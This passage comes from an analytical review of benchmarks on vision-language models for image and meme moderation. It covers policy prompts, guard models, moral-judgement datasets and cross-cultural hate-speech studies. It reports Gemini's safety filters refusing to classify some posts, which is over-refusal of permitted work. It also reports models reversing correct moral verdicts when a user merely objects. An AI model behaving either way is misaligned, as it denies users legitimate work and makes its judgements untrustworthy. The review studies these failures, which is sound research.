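The likely explanation is that the descriptions are broad and the detailed rules contain the limits. Bluesky describes "rude" as including "crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose". A post swearing at a broken printer could fit that description, but the detailed rules exempt crude language that attacks nobody, as well as harsh criticism with some substance. Similarly, the description of "graphic media" covers anything "potentially disturbing", while the detailed rules list content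 such as severe wounds and corpses. Without the detailed rules, a model has to judge which pictures are disturbing from what it learned in training.

For Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, about 95% of verdicts on random posts stayed the same regardless of how much of the policy the model was given. But 5% of the 988 posts is about 49, twice the number of unsafe posts, so a few changed verdicts can change precision substantially.

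Some of the detailed rules were not in Bluesky's own words. The researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet, turn Hive's documentation into policy points for the labels that Bluesky applies automatically. They drew on phrases in Bluesky's transparency report for the labels that staff apply. The detailed rules and the researchers' codebook also shared some exceptions, such as figurative threats and political criticism. Part of the improvement may therefore come from telling the models how the researchers interpreted the policy.

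The alternative was to guide the models by precedent. The prompt contained the label descriptions, ten posts that Bluesky had given each label, and ten safe posts. The researchers chose these examples at random, by how typical they were of the label, or by how closely they resembled the post under review.

Typical examples worked best. Gemini scored 0.59 with them, almost the same as with the written policy. Gemma 4 found 22 of the 24 unsafe posts instead of 16, but its wrong flags rose from 22 to 48.

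Models performed worst when given the examples most similar to the post they were judging. On average, the ten models wrongly flagged 14% of acceptable random posts when given typical examples and 29% when given similar ones. "Rude" was the most common wrong label. The researchers suspect that the models matched superficial words and visual cues.

The choice of examples probably encouraged this. Each prompt contained up to 90 violations that resembled the post but only ten safe posts, all from verified organisations. A news outlet's posts can't teach a model much about which swearing is acceptable between friends. Lookalike posts that moderators had reviewed and allowed might have worked much better. The researchers also didn't combine examples with the full written policy.

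### What it would cost

Running the whole benchmark with the full policy cost $41 for Gemini and $63 for GPT-5.6, or between one and two cents a post. With typical examples, the cost rose to $113 for Gemini and $2,001 for GPT-5.6, because every prompt included dozens of extra posts and pictures.

Bluesky's users made 1.41 billion posts in 2025. At the benchmark's prices, checking all of them against the written policy would cost about $14 million with Gemini or $22 million with GPT-5.6. Using examples with GPT-5.6 would cost about $700 million. Gemma 4 is free to download and processed 49 posts with pictures a minute on one high-end chip. About 55 such chips running continuously could handle Bluesky's average traffic, though peaks would require more.

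Another practical advantage of open models is that none of them refused to classify a post. Gemini's safety filters blocked up to 0.7% of the moderated posts when the model had the written policy, and up to 11% when it had examples, some of which were explicit.

At one cent an item, checking each 100 billion of Meta's posts and comments would cost $1 billion, and Meta's much longer policy would raise the cost. A platform of that size would probably run a cheap classifier first and send only doubtful posts to a VLM. The VLM would then never check posts the classifier wrongly scored as harmless, so the platform would lose some of the extra recall that makes VLMs attractive.

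### Guard models given Bluesky's policy

One might expect guard models to beat general models at this task. On the random posts, they did worse:

| Model | Policy | Correct flags | Wrong flags | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 10 | 104 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 12 | 62 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 20 | 46 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 23 | 315 | 0.13 |
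| Mistral Small 3.2 | Bluesky's | 21 | 75 | 0.35 |

Llama Guard did better with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, but it still found fewer unsafe posts and wrongly flagged more safe ones than Llama 4 Scout, the larger general model it came from. It often passed insults and non-sexual nudity, although both were grounds for a label under the policy. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on one fixed taxonomy made the model hard to steer towards another. This is plausible, and it fits Llama Guard's low score when Song and colleagues tested it with pairs of opposing policies. But Llama Guard's smaller size may also explain part of its weaker performance.

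Shieldstral probably produced its 315 wrong flags because the researchers asked it ten separate questions about each post and counted a single "yes" as a flag. If each question wrongly produced a "yes" for 4% of acceptable posts, and the errors were independent, the ten together would flag 34% of them. A higher threshold would have removed some of the wrong flags, but the researchers kept the default. A fixed taxonomy can't explain the wrong flags, because Mistral built Shieldstral to accept new policies. Mistral Small is eight times as large as Shieldstral, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

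### Different readings of the same rules

On the moderated posts, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 usually chose the same label. The researchers studied the disagreements by having each model explain its verdict and quote the parts of the policy that supported it. They had divided the policy into 177 rules, 40% of which neither model quoted.

When the models gave the same label, they also tended to quote the same rules. The rank correlation between how often each model quoted each rule was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. When they gave different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58.

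For example, one user wrote that "punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled the post a threat and quoted the ban on promoting violence. Qwen allowed it and quoted the protection for provocative political opinion. Bluesky's policy contains both rules but doesn't specify which takes priority.

Two of the researchers then judged every disagreement, choosing Gemma's decision, Qwen's, both or neither. Their kappa was 0.27. When one model had labelled a post "rude" and the other had passed it, the two researchers agreed on the better decision 40% of the time. These were the hardest posts, so the low agreement may not extend to ordinary ones. The quotations are also weak evidence of why the models disagreed, since each model produced them after its verdict. Still, a model can lose points on such posts for interpreting the policy as another careful person would.

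*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Naveed and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for text. Seven models were given Bluesky's one-sentence definition of "rude" and about 1,300 posts, of which 520 (about 40%) carried that label. The models' verdicts matched those of Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91% of posts. Two of the researchers also judged the posts, and agreement among them and the moderators ranged from 83% to 92%, so the models agreed with the moderators about as often as people agreed with each other. The label is far less common in ordinary traffic, so the models' precision would be lower there.

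### Finding the exception and the missing fact

A model can label an image correctly without applying the rules correctly. It might approve the Pink October picture because it recognised the exception for breast cancer awareness, or because it failed to detect the nipples. Lu and colleagues designed RuleSafe-VL to distinguish between these two cases.

The researchers took public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury, and broke them into 93 conditions. These concern content, such as a visible wound; context, such as an audience of children; or justification, such as medical teaching. The researchers also recorded 92 relations between conditions. For example, an exception for breast cancer awareness *overrides* the ban on showing nipples. Other conditions decide whether a rule applies, change how strict it is, or have no effect on it.

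The benchmark pairs these rules with 2,166 cases, each a picture with text. The table gives the best model's score on each of the benchmark's four tasks, along with the average score of two trained experts. The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the possible answers so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

| Task | Best model | Score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the conditions that a case meets | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
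| Identify how conditions interact | Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Judge whether the evidence is enough to decide | Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the missing context is supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1 | 91.5 |

The results for LlavaGuard, the guard model with nine categories, show why the separate tasks are useful. It scored 83.7 at finding content conditions, higher than all the other models, but only 35.9 on justifications and 4.7 on the relations between rules. It could recognise an injury better than the general models, but often failed to recognise that the post was a medical explanation.

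Lu and colleagues call these relations the clearest bottleneck. That may overstate the practical problem, because the task requires the model to name each relation in the researchers' vocabulary. A person can correctly apply an exception to a ban without knowing that the benchmark calls this an "override". Even the two experts who first labelled the relations disagreed on some of them, with a kappa of 0.76.

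The final task is closer to real moderation. The model receives a case that can't be decided from the picture and text alone, along with an audience (general or children) and a purpose (none, medical, educational or public safety), and decides whether the post complies. The researchers also measured how many cases a model judged correctly in every context they supplied. The best model did this for 35% of cases, and the experts for 84%. A model may therefore correctly allow a picture of a wound in a medical lesson but get the same case wrong when the audience or purpose changes.

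The researchers suspect that the strongest models force a decision when they should wait for more context, but the evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7% on cases where the text, the picture and the two together were all insufficient. But it also scored only 8% on cases where each of them was sufficient, and a model that always forced a decision would have scored 100% on those.

Small differences between models call for some caution because of how the researchers made the labels. GPT-5.5 and a Claude 4.6 model each judged every case twice. Experts settled the cases where these four judgements differed, but checked only a random 300 of those where all four agreed. If the two models shared a mistake, it could have been recorded as the correct answer, and this could favour Claude Opus 4.6, which came first on two tasks. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the models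 and the experts.

More explicit rules did little to help the models judge whether they had enough evidence. Adding the list of conditions and relations to the prompt raised scores by at most 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.8. Detailed rules clearly helped in ModerationBench, but there they gave the models limits and exceptions that the short descriptions lacked. The models in RuleSafe-VL already had the policy text, and the list restated the same rules in a more orderly form. Writing down an unstated exception is therefore likely to help a model more than reorganising the rules it already has.

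## Tests of models' own moral judgements about images

No written policy covers every picture, so a model judges some pictures by what it learned in training. Researchers have tried to measure the moral standards it applies in those cases by asking models directly about right and wrong, with no policy in the prompt.

### From psychology photographs to a classifier

Much of this work builds on a set of photographs assembled for psychology experiments, which Crone, Bode and colleagues describe in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (2018). They paid 476 people, about 90% in the US and the rest in India, to find online pictures illustrating moral concepts such as theft, loyalty and degradation. They left out cartoons, pictures of famous people and pictures with prominent text, which excluded images like the Pink October post, and kept 2,941 photographs.

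Another 2,716 people then rated the photographs. Of these, 1,812 were online workers in the US and 904 were undergraduates at the University of Melbourne. They rated what each picture portrayed on a 1 to 5 scale from "immoral/blameworthy" to "moral/praiseworthy". They also rated how much it made them think of each of the five concerns in moral foundations theory. Crone and colleagues used the theory because it was broad and popular, but did not claim it covers all of morality.

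Individual raters agreed only moderately about how moral a picture was, and poorly about the five foundations. The averages were still very reliable, because each came from about 35 ratings. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3 and k = 35, the result is 10.5 ÷ 11.2, or 0.94. Another 35 people from the same pool would therefore give nearly the same average, even though any two of them might disagree.

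Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, turned these averages into labels for a classifier called Q16. It is named after question 16 of a questionnaire for documenting datasets, on whether the data might offend, threaten or upset a viewer. They labelled the 962 pictures with an average below 2.5 "inappropriate" and used the 712 with an average above 3.5 as counterexamples. They dropped the other 1,267 pictures, 43% of the database.

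The researchers left CLIP's encoders unchanged and adjusted only the two text vectors it compared with each image, until one was closer to the low-rated pictures and the other to the high-rated ones. Q16 correctly classified 96.3% of photographs held back from training, and only 60 training pictures were enough to pass 90%. But the test included only pictures with clearly low or high average ratings, because the researchers had dropped those in the middle, where a moderator would most need help.

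Schramowski and colleagues then ran a stricter version of Q16 on ImageNet. It flagged 40,501 of 1.33 million pictures, or about 3%. Some were plainly serious, including pictures of Nazi symbols and a murder with a screwdriver, and misogynistic pictures that an earlier manual search had missed. But the largest groups were gas masks (797), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725), and Q16 also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders.

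A tick isn't blameworthy, so Q16 seems to have learned what is unpleasant as well as what is immoral. This fits an earlier result from the research, where "positive" and "negative" worked better than "moral" and "immoral" as descriptions of the two classes.

In a second dataset, Q16 flagged a picture of American soldiers posing with dead bodies at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq. The flag fits the question the raters had answered, since the picture shows something deeply immoral. But pictures like it are also evidence of a crime, so a platform may have good reason to leave them up. Schramowski and colleagues advised against using Q16's flags to remove specific pictures, and warned that Q16 may mainly reflect the moral views of the 2,716 raters. LlavaGuard's first training images came from the database they had rated.

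### What averaging removes

Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, used the same ratings to reorganise CLIP's vectors by moral theme. They first trained a classifier to mark each picture as showing a virtue, a vice or neither for each of the five foundations, then used it to label pictures from ImageNet and a large web collection. The classifier, rather than people, supplied the moral labels for 84% of the 15,000 pictures in the final dataset.

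The researchers then trained CLIP to give similar vectors to images and texts with similar moral labels. For two sets of labels A and B, the target similarity was

2 × |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B| − 1

The target is 1 if the two sets of labels are identical and −1 if they share no labels. If one item has the virtues of care and loyalty and the other has only care, they share one label out of two, so the target is 0.

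The training changed which images the model retrieved as similar. When the researchers searched for pictures similar to a historic photograph of a handshake, the original CLIP returned other black-and-white photographs, while MoralCLIP returned scenes of people working together, talking, and spending time with a dog.

The labels were less convincing. When people checked 200 pictures, their agreement with one another ranged from 0.18 for fairness to 0.42 for care. The classifier's agreement with the majority was 0.45 for care but only 0.02 for authority, which is hardly better than chance, although the sample was small.

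Condez and colleagues acknowledge that combining thousands of ratings into single labels means "effectively averaging out cultural variation". If half the raters give a picture 1 and the other half give it 5, its average is 3, the same as for a picture of a lamp post that everyone rates 3. Q16's makers would have dropped both as neutral. The published database includes the spread of ratings for each picture, so developers could have told the two apart.

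However, the spread in ratings reflects only the people surveyed, who were all either online workers in the US or students in Melbourne. Most of the world's cultural variation is therefore missing from both the spread and the averages.

Scores learned from these ratings can also put some regions at a disadvantage. In *Visual moral inference and communication*, Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) used CLIP's image vectors to predict average morality ratings, and explained 67% of the variation in pictures held back for testing. Automatic captions explained at most 45%, so the pictures contained moral cues that the captions missed. When the researchers scored *New York Times* photographs, those from US news scored as more moral than those from news about Africa and the Middle East, most of which showed war or its aftermath. A platform that flagged pictures with low scores would therefore flag more news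 photographs from those regions, whether or not they broke any rule.

### Asking models what is wrong

Newer benchmarks ask VLMs moral questions in words. For *Moralise*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 2,481 pairs of real pictures and short texts from sites such as Pinterest and Reddit. They sorted the pairs into 13 moral topics, including integrity, harm, loyalty and liberty. In some pairs the text conveys the violation, and in others the picture does. They asked 19 models whether each scene was morally wrong and which topic it violated.

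*M³oralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is based on 116 short scenarios that psychologists wrote to illustrate a later version of moral foundations theory, which adds liberty as a sixth foundation. GPT-4o wrote ten variations of each scenario, an image generator drew them, and the researchers added speech bubbles. Ten models judged whether the behaviour was wrong, named the foundation it violated, and chose which of two lines they would say in the character's place.

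| Task | Best model | Score | Worst model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORALISE: wrong or not | Gemma 3 27B | 89.6% | LLaVA 7B | 65.3% |
| MORALISE: name a violated topic | o4-mini | 72.8% | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 12.1% |
| M³oralBench: wrong or not | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.1% | LLaVA 1.5 | 51.6% |
| M³oralBench: name the foundation | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.5% | Qwen-VL | 14.1% |
| M³oralBench: choose what to say | GPT-4o | 86.0% | mPLUG-Owl2 | 48.0% |

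Models were much better at judging whether a scene was morally wrong than at identifying what was wrong with it. Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave the correct verdict on 86% of the MORALISE scenes but named a correct topic for only 12% of the violations. A platform that put such a model's explanation in a removal notice might give the wrong reason for a correct removal.

Which topics are hardest depends partly on how each benchmark divides up morality. In MORALISE, three OpenAI models named the right topic for 88% of harm cases but only 45% of care cases. M³oralBench treats care and harm as one foundation, which was among its easiest. Models probably label some care cases, such as a neglected patient, as "harm", and that mistake is little evidence of poor moral judgement.

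The OpenAI models did worst on sanctity in MORALISE, with 80% of their verdicts correct, and Yan and colleagues list sanctity and loyalty as the weakest areas in M³oralBench. The loyalty results may be partly due to the answer key. When psychologists surveyed people about the original scenarios, an average of 82% called the loyalty ones wrong, compared with 97% for fairness. One loyalty scenario is a cheerleader booing her own school's team, and a model marked as mistaken about it may be agreeing with the minority of people.

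That explanation fits sanctity violations less well, because people rated them the most serious. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models had too little training data on such sensitive subjects.

M³oralBench has two further weaknesses. In the task where models choose what to say, GPT-4o wrote both of the options, so it may have had an advantage when it beat the next-best model by 26 points. For the "wrong or not" task, the researchers made an acceptable version of each scene by changing only the words in the speech bubble. One original scenario is a woman spraying graffiti on the steps of a courthouse. If the picture shows her doing it, a harmless remark doesn't make the act acceptable, but a model that answered "wrong" would be marked incorrect.

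MORALISE better separates how models judge pictures from how they judge text. Models did worse, and differed more from one another, when the moral violation was in the picture than when it was in the text. A model's overall score may therefore overstate how well it judges pictures.

### How much a picture changes a judgement

In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied how pictures affect people's moral judgements. For example, whether it is acceptable to "drink something to cool off" depends on what is in the glass. The researchers took everyday situations from Commonsense NormBank, a text collection with moral labels, and used image generators to create settings for them. Workers in the US and the UK rated 32,212 combinations of an act and a picture from 1 (very unacceptable) to 5. They also said whether the text, the picture or both had influenced them most.

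Park and colleagues report that 68% of human judgements shifted after people saw the image. The figure comes from comparing the new ratings with NormBank's older text-only labels, which were much coarser, with categories such as "you should" and "you should not". The study didn't have people rate the acts first without the pictures, so the figure doesn't show that raters changed their minds.

In *MM-SCALE*, 82% of ratings differed from the old label in scenarios where raters said they had relied on the picture, and the figure was the same where they said they had relied on the text alone. This is a reason to doubt that pictures caused most of the shifts, because the text-only figure should then have been much lower. The new raters and the finer scale could explain much of the difference from the old labels. Showing the picture to a random half of the raters would measure its effect properly.

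The researchers also fine-tuned four VLMs on the ratings. The best method trained a model to rank all the acts for each picture in the same order as people did. But a version of Qwen2-VL trained this way still rated as acceptable 42% of the acts that people had rated 2.5 or lower. Moderation needs a decision on each picture, so a model that ranks acts well can still make many errors if its scores are too high.

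### When a user objects

A model may change its moral judgement when a user disagrees with it. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models whether the behaviour in a picture was morally wrong, using 1,264 pictures from MORALISE and 600 from M³oralBench. Whatever the model answered, they then disagreed and asked it to reconsider, but gave no new evidence.

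On the MORALISE pictures, the share of verdicts that models reversed after an objection ranged from 2.5% for GPT-4o to 66% for InternVL3.5-38B, an open model. InternVL3.5-38B reversed 61% of its correct verdicts and 72% of its incorrect ones, so it changed its answer more or less regardless of whether it had been right.

For moderation, the direction of the flip matters more than the total. A user whose picture the platform has removed wants the model to go from "wrong" to "not wrong". Someone who reported a picture that the platform then left up wants the opposite. Dividing the published flips by the number of first verdicts of each kind gives these rates for the MORALISE pictures:

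| Model | "Wrong" changed to "not wrong" | "Not wrong" changed to "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36% | 20% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 34% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 18% | 4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 10% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 20% |

InternVL3.5-38B flipped its verdict most often overall, but it would seldom have reversed a removal on a user's appeal. It would have been far more useful to a group trying to get someone else's picture taken down. GPT-4o looks very steady, but the share of pictures on which it gave no clear verdict rose from 22% to 45% after the objection. That could be sensible if a platform sent those pictures to a human reviewer.

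This weakness matters in an appeal if the same model receives the complaint in a conversation that includes its first verdict. It matters much less if a person decides the appeal or a fresh run of the model judges the picture again. Even when staff supervise appeals, a model that drafts a recommendation for them could pass on its changed verdict.

Rabby and colleagues tested a remedy that deletes the conversation, runs the model five more times on the picture alone and takes a majority vote. It cut InternVL3.5-38B's flips from 66% to 7%, but it also deletes anything useful the user wrote. If the cousin explained in an appeal that the bare-breasted dance was part of a ceremony, the model would never receive the explanation.

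A good appeal system should change its verdict when a user supplies a relevant fact and keep it when the user merely objects. The study tested only appeals that merely objected, so a model that ignored every appeal would have had a perfect score.

### From moral scores to moderation

The summary of *MORALISE* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, concludes that AI systems need better ways to understand moral situations before people use them in sensitive settings. That seems reasonable for a system that gives moral advice. For moderation, the conclusion also depends on whether a model that agrees with the answer key makes better decisions under a platform's policy, which none of these studies tested.

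There are good reasons to doubt that results on these benchmarks predict how well a model moderates images. The benchmarks mostly test judgements of whether a picture shows something wrong, while a moderator has to decide whether a post breaks a rule. A photograph of a student cheating in an exam shows wrongdoing, but few platforms would remove it. Meta's rules forbid a photograph of a woman sunbathing topless on a beach where everyone does so, though many people would see nothing wrong with it.

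A model could therefore score 95% on a moral benchmark and still moderate badly because it ignores exceptions in the written rules. A model that disagrees with the benchmark's answer key about nudity, loyalty and swearing could still apply those rules faithfully. A version of SafeGuard-VL has shown this gap between recognising risky content and following a policy.

The answer keys also come from small groups. Graduate students in fields related to machine learning labelled MORALISE, discarded poor examples and settled the topics by majority vote. Park and colleagues removed the 5% or so of items on which their raters differed most. Such cleaning makes a key more consistent, but it can also remove the disputed pictures on which a model's own moral views would matter most. Most of the models tested are at least a year old. Newer ones may well score higher, but that would only show closer agreement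 with the same people.

Moral benchmarks are more relevant where a policy leaves a gap, but a general score doesn't show how a model will tend to judge a particular kind of picture. *ModerationBench* came closer to measuring this with its runs on Bluesky's short label descriptions alone. A platform could run the same kind of test on its own rules by deleting one exception from the prompt, such as the one for breastfeeding, and counting how many verdicts change. If hardly any do, the model was either applying the exception because of its training or ignoring it even when it was in the prompt, and the verdicts would show which.

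## Tests of one model across several cultures

Researchers compare one model's verdicts with judgements from several cultures to find out whether it suits some cultures better than others. An answer key from one small group of people can't show this. A model can miss local harm, such as an insult that only people from the region recognise, or wrongly flag a local custom, such as the dance in the cousin's photograph.

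### The same memes in five countries

For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2025) showed the same 300 memes to people in the US, Germany, Mexico, India and China. They took the memes from a mainly English-language website and dropped captions that relied on wordplay. They used Google Translate to translate the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected the translations. Each of the 445 raters read a UN definition of hate speech and judged memes, both in their own language. At least five people per country judged each meme, and the majority decided its label.

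American raters labelled the smallest share of the memes as hate speech (51%), and Chinese raters labelled the largest (63%). The table shows how often raters from two countries gave a meme the same label.

| Topic | Memes | Average of all pairs | US and Germany | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 61 | 78% | 83% | US and India, 74% |
| Ethnicity | 81 | 77% | 81% | US and India, 70% |
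| Political issues | 44 | 75% | 77% | US and China, 61% |
| Nationality | 95 | 69% | 72% | US and India, 62% |
| Transgender people | 19 | 61% | 73% | US and China, 42% |
| All | 300 | 74% | 78% | US and India, 67% |

Germany and India had the next-lowest overall agreement, at about 69%. The 42% agreement between the US and China on memes about transgender people is based on only 19 memes, of which they agreed on eight.

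Correcting for chance makes the differences look larger. The US and India would have agreed on about 50% of memes by chance, given how often each country chose "hate speech", so their 67% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.34. The kappa for the US and Germany is 0.56.

One meme had the caption "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German raters considered it hateful. People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints over what happened in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the events set off a dispute about refugees. Someone who has never heard of that night has little reason to object to the caption.

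Much of the disagreement has nothing to do with countries. When Bui and colleagues drew two groups of five ratings at random from all the countries, the groups disagreed on about 21% of memes. Pairs of countries disagreed on 26% on average, and seven of the ten pairs disagreed significantly more than the random groups did. The study didn't compare two panels from the same country, which would have been a more direct check. The researchers also chose the memes so that two early raters had split on a fifth of them, which makes the set more contested than ordinary uploads.

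The researchers asked seven people with ties to both countries to explain why Americans and Indians disagreed. About 85% of the reasons they gave concerned culture, such as which groups count as vulnerable minorities or whether a stereotype exists in India. Only 5% were translation errors. One rater explained that a joke about a father disciplining his children would insult the father in India, where people expect him to have that authority.

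### Whose judgements the models matched

Bui and colleagues then had five large VLMs from 2024 judge the memes. They tested each model on all five languages, with and without the caption typed into the prompt, which made 50 combinations. The model matched the American labels best in 42 of them. Indian labels were the worst match in 30 combinations and Chinese labels in 19.

GPT-4o judged the English memes from the image alone and matched 76% of American labels, 72% of German, 69% of Mexican, 69% of Chinese and 63% of Indian ones. The model may have learned American norms, but leniency could explain part of the American lead. A model that called every meme acceptable would match 49% of American labels and 37% of Chinese ones. Leniency can't explain the low score for India, because Indians and Germans labelled almost the same share of memes as hateful, yet GPT-4o matched German labels nine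 percentage points more often.

A platform might try to fix this by writing the prompt in the local language or naming the country. The table gives GPT-4o's results with the caption included in the prompt.

| Labels, with memes in the local language | English prompt | Local-language prompt | English prompt naming the country | Match with US labels, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.3% | 71.6% | 69.3% | 74.2% |
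| Mexican | 70.5% | 70.3% | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| Indian | 63.9% | 64.9% | 61.2% | 71.3% |
| Chinese | 69.5% | 70.2% | 68.1% | 72.9% |

Neither method worked. Changing the language made almost no difference, and naming the country slightly lowered the match in all four cases, although none of these changes was statistically significant. Qwen2-VL, the other model in this test, matched Indian labels five points better with a Hindi prompt, but it also matched the other four countries' labels four to seven points better. The Hindi prompt therefore probably helped it understand the task rather than Indian views in particular.

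Training on local labels looked more promising. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller Qwen2-VL model on each country's labels in turn and tested it on memes left out of the training. Training on Indian labels raised its match with Indian raters from 62.3% to 69.4%. Training on German labels raised the match with Indian raters to 67.5%, so roughly three quarters of the gain came from practice at judging memes and perhaps a quarter from learning the Indian raters' views. Before fine-tuning, the model had matched Mexican labels slightly better than American ones, so the tilt toward American labels isn't universal.

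The choice of memes may have contributed to the tilt. They came from a website used mostly in English, and the political topics came from a list of issues in a US election. Models trained largely on English web pages have probably seen many similar jokes and Americans' reactions to them.

### Memes from six languages

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, avoided most of this problem by using memes that researchers had collected in Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian and Spanish. Their German set, however, consists of English memes with translated captions. They tested seven general models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5-VL, InstructBLIP, and the Chinese and English versions of CogVLM2.

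Platforms often translate a post into English and then check the translation. To test the effect of translation, the researchers used Google Translate to translate each caption into the other five languages. All the models, large and small, scored higher with the original caption than with a translated one.

Translation can create false positives. The caption of one Arabic meme, a complaint from a lovers' quarrel, translates into English as "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers take it as a harmless exaggeration, roughly "you've put me off dating". The English version combines the word "hate" with a protected group, and a model flagged it. Translation can also hide insults. Sarcasm in Bengali memes often became a bland statement in English, and the model then passed the memes.

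Native speakers rated samples of the translations from 1 to 4 (best) for how well they preserved the meaning. German to English scored 4, Bengali to English 3.0 and Spanish to English 2.9. The experiment translated only the typed caption and left any words in the picture unchanged, so the models sometimes had to combine two languages. A system that translated both might lose less. Current VLMs can process many languages directly, so a platform has little reason to translate first.

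When the prompt contained no examples, five of the seven models did worse on average with instructions in the meme's own language than with instructions in English. GPT-4o mini's average F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.55, Gemini's hardly changed, and only InstructBLIP, the weakest model, improved much. Wang and colleagues recommend prompting in the meme's own language, but these results are less clear than the study's summary suggests.

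Adding one example of each label, chosen by native speakers, helped more. With these examples and a local-language prompt, all seven models scored higher than with an English prompt and no examples. InstructBLIP's score rose from 0.31 to 0.59, and Gemini's from 0.67 to 0.68. With examples, GPT-4o mini did equally well whether the instructions were in English or the local language, so the examples seem to matter more than the language. The researchers tried only one set of examples, and another might work less well.

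Some of the test sets also appear to have been very small. The published German scores are consistent with a test set of 19 memes, 8 acceptable and 11 hateful. In a set that size, changing the verdict on one acceptable meme moves the false positive rate by 12.5 percentage points. The Italian scores are consistent with a test set of 100 memes.

The researchers also trained specialised models, each on a single language. These models did well in closely related languages, such as Spanish and Italian, but badly in distant ones. Partly for this reason, the researchers suggest combining local models with general ones.

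### Scenes that are harmful in one region

Some images look ordinary to most people but carry a serious insult in one place. A garland of shoes, for example, can be a caste insult in South Asia, and Indian courts have treated it as one. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected such symbols, gestures and practices from court cases, catalogues of hate symbols and lists of censored terms. Each item needed at least two independent sources, and two student researchers for each region, at least one of them a native speaker, had to agree that it was harmful there.

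A language model then wrote instructions for an image generator, describing everyday scenes built around these items. After native speakers checked the scenes, the benchmark had 10,709 of them from six regions. It also had 2,648 control items, whose harm is clear without local knowledge.

The researchers used one model, Qwen3.5-27B, as seven different judges. Six each played an anthropologist from one region and received a paragraph of general knowledge about its history, taboos and coded references. The seventh, a culture-blind judge, received no such information. Each judge read a description of a scene instead of viewing a picture, and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the scene fitted a kind of harm named in the prompt, such as political or religious harm.

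On the region-specific scenes, the judge with knowledge of the right region gave an average score of 7.74, and the culture-blind judge gave 6.92. On the control items, their averages were 6.63 and 6.65. If the regional role had made the model harsher on everything, its control scores should have risen too.

However, the culture-blind judge gave these scenes an average of 6.92, higher than the 6.65 it gave the plainly harmful items. It did notice harm in them, probably because the prompt named the kind of harm to look for. Jang and colleagues point out that a moderator without that hint might miss more. The averages also don't show how many verdicts would change. With a threshold of 5, both judges would flag a scene that one scored 6.9 and the other 7.7.

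Unlike the culture-blind judge, the regional judges were given regional knowledge and told to consider coded and symbolic meanings. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers ran a knowledge-swap control on the East Asian scenes. They replaced only the paragraph of knowledge and kept the judge's role, instructions and prompt length the same.

| Knowledge given to the judge | Average score for East Asian scenes |
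|---|---|
| East Asia's | 7.67 |
| None (culture-blind judge) | 7.45 |
| Europe's | 7.16 |

The judge with European knowledge was also told to look for hidden meanings, but it scored lower than the judge with no regional knowledge. That instruction alone is therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores of the judge with East Asian knowledge. The researchers suggest that the European judge was looking for European far-right symbols that weren't there. A platform that gives its model knowledge of the wrong culture can therefore get worse results than if it gave the model none.

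The control is good evidence that the content of the knowledge matters, but it also suggests a smaller effect than the main result. East Asian knowledge raised the score by only 0.22 over the culture-blind judge, while the gap for East Asian scenes in the main test was about 0.95 with the same underlying model. The size of the gap evidently depends on how the test is set up.

A small pilot with 120 items also suggests this. The researchers told all the judges to look for coded meanings and told the regional judges not to inflate their scores, and the gap disappeared (−0.10). They removed both instructions for the main test because they thought the hint told the culture-blind judge what to look for. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a judge overlooks without a hint. But a platform wants to close the gap, and the pilot suggests that one extra sentence in the prompt might close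 much of it. This is worth testing at full scale, along with how many harmless scenes the sentence causes a model to flag.

The gap was widest for North American scenes, at 1.25, and narrowest for European ones, at 0.55. Western and Eastern regions had almost the same gap. These results fit poorly with the idea that models know American culture and overlook others. The North American gap was probably wider than the European one because the North American scenes relied on obscure numbers and symbols, while the European ones used far-right codes known around the world. Among the kinds of harm, political scenes had the most consistent gap, from 0.97 in the Middle East to 2.15 in East Asia. For fraud and self-harm, where local knowledge matters less, the culture-blind judge scored slightly higher than the regional ones.

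Eight other models judged the East Asian scenes after being given a simpler regional role. Seven, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also scored these scenes higher with the role than without it, by a larger margin than on the control items. The filters built into several image generators missed nearly all of the region-specific items they were tested on, although Llama Guard 4 flagged just over half.

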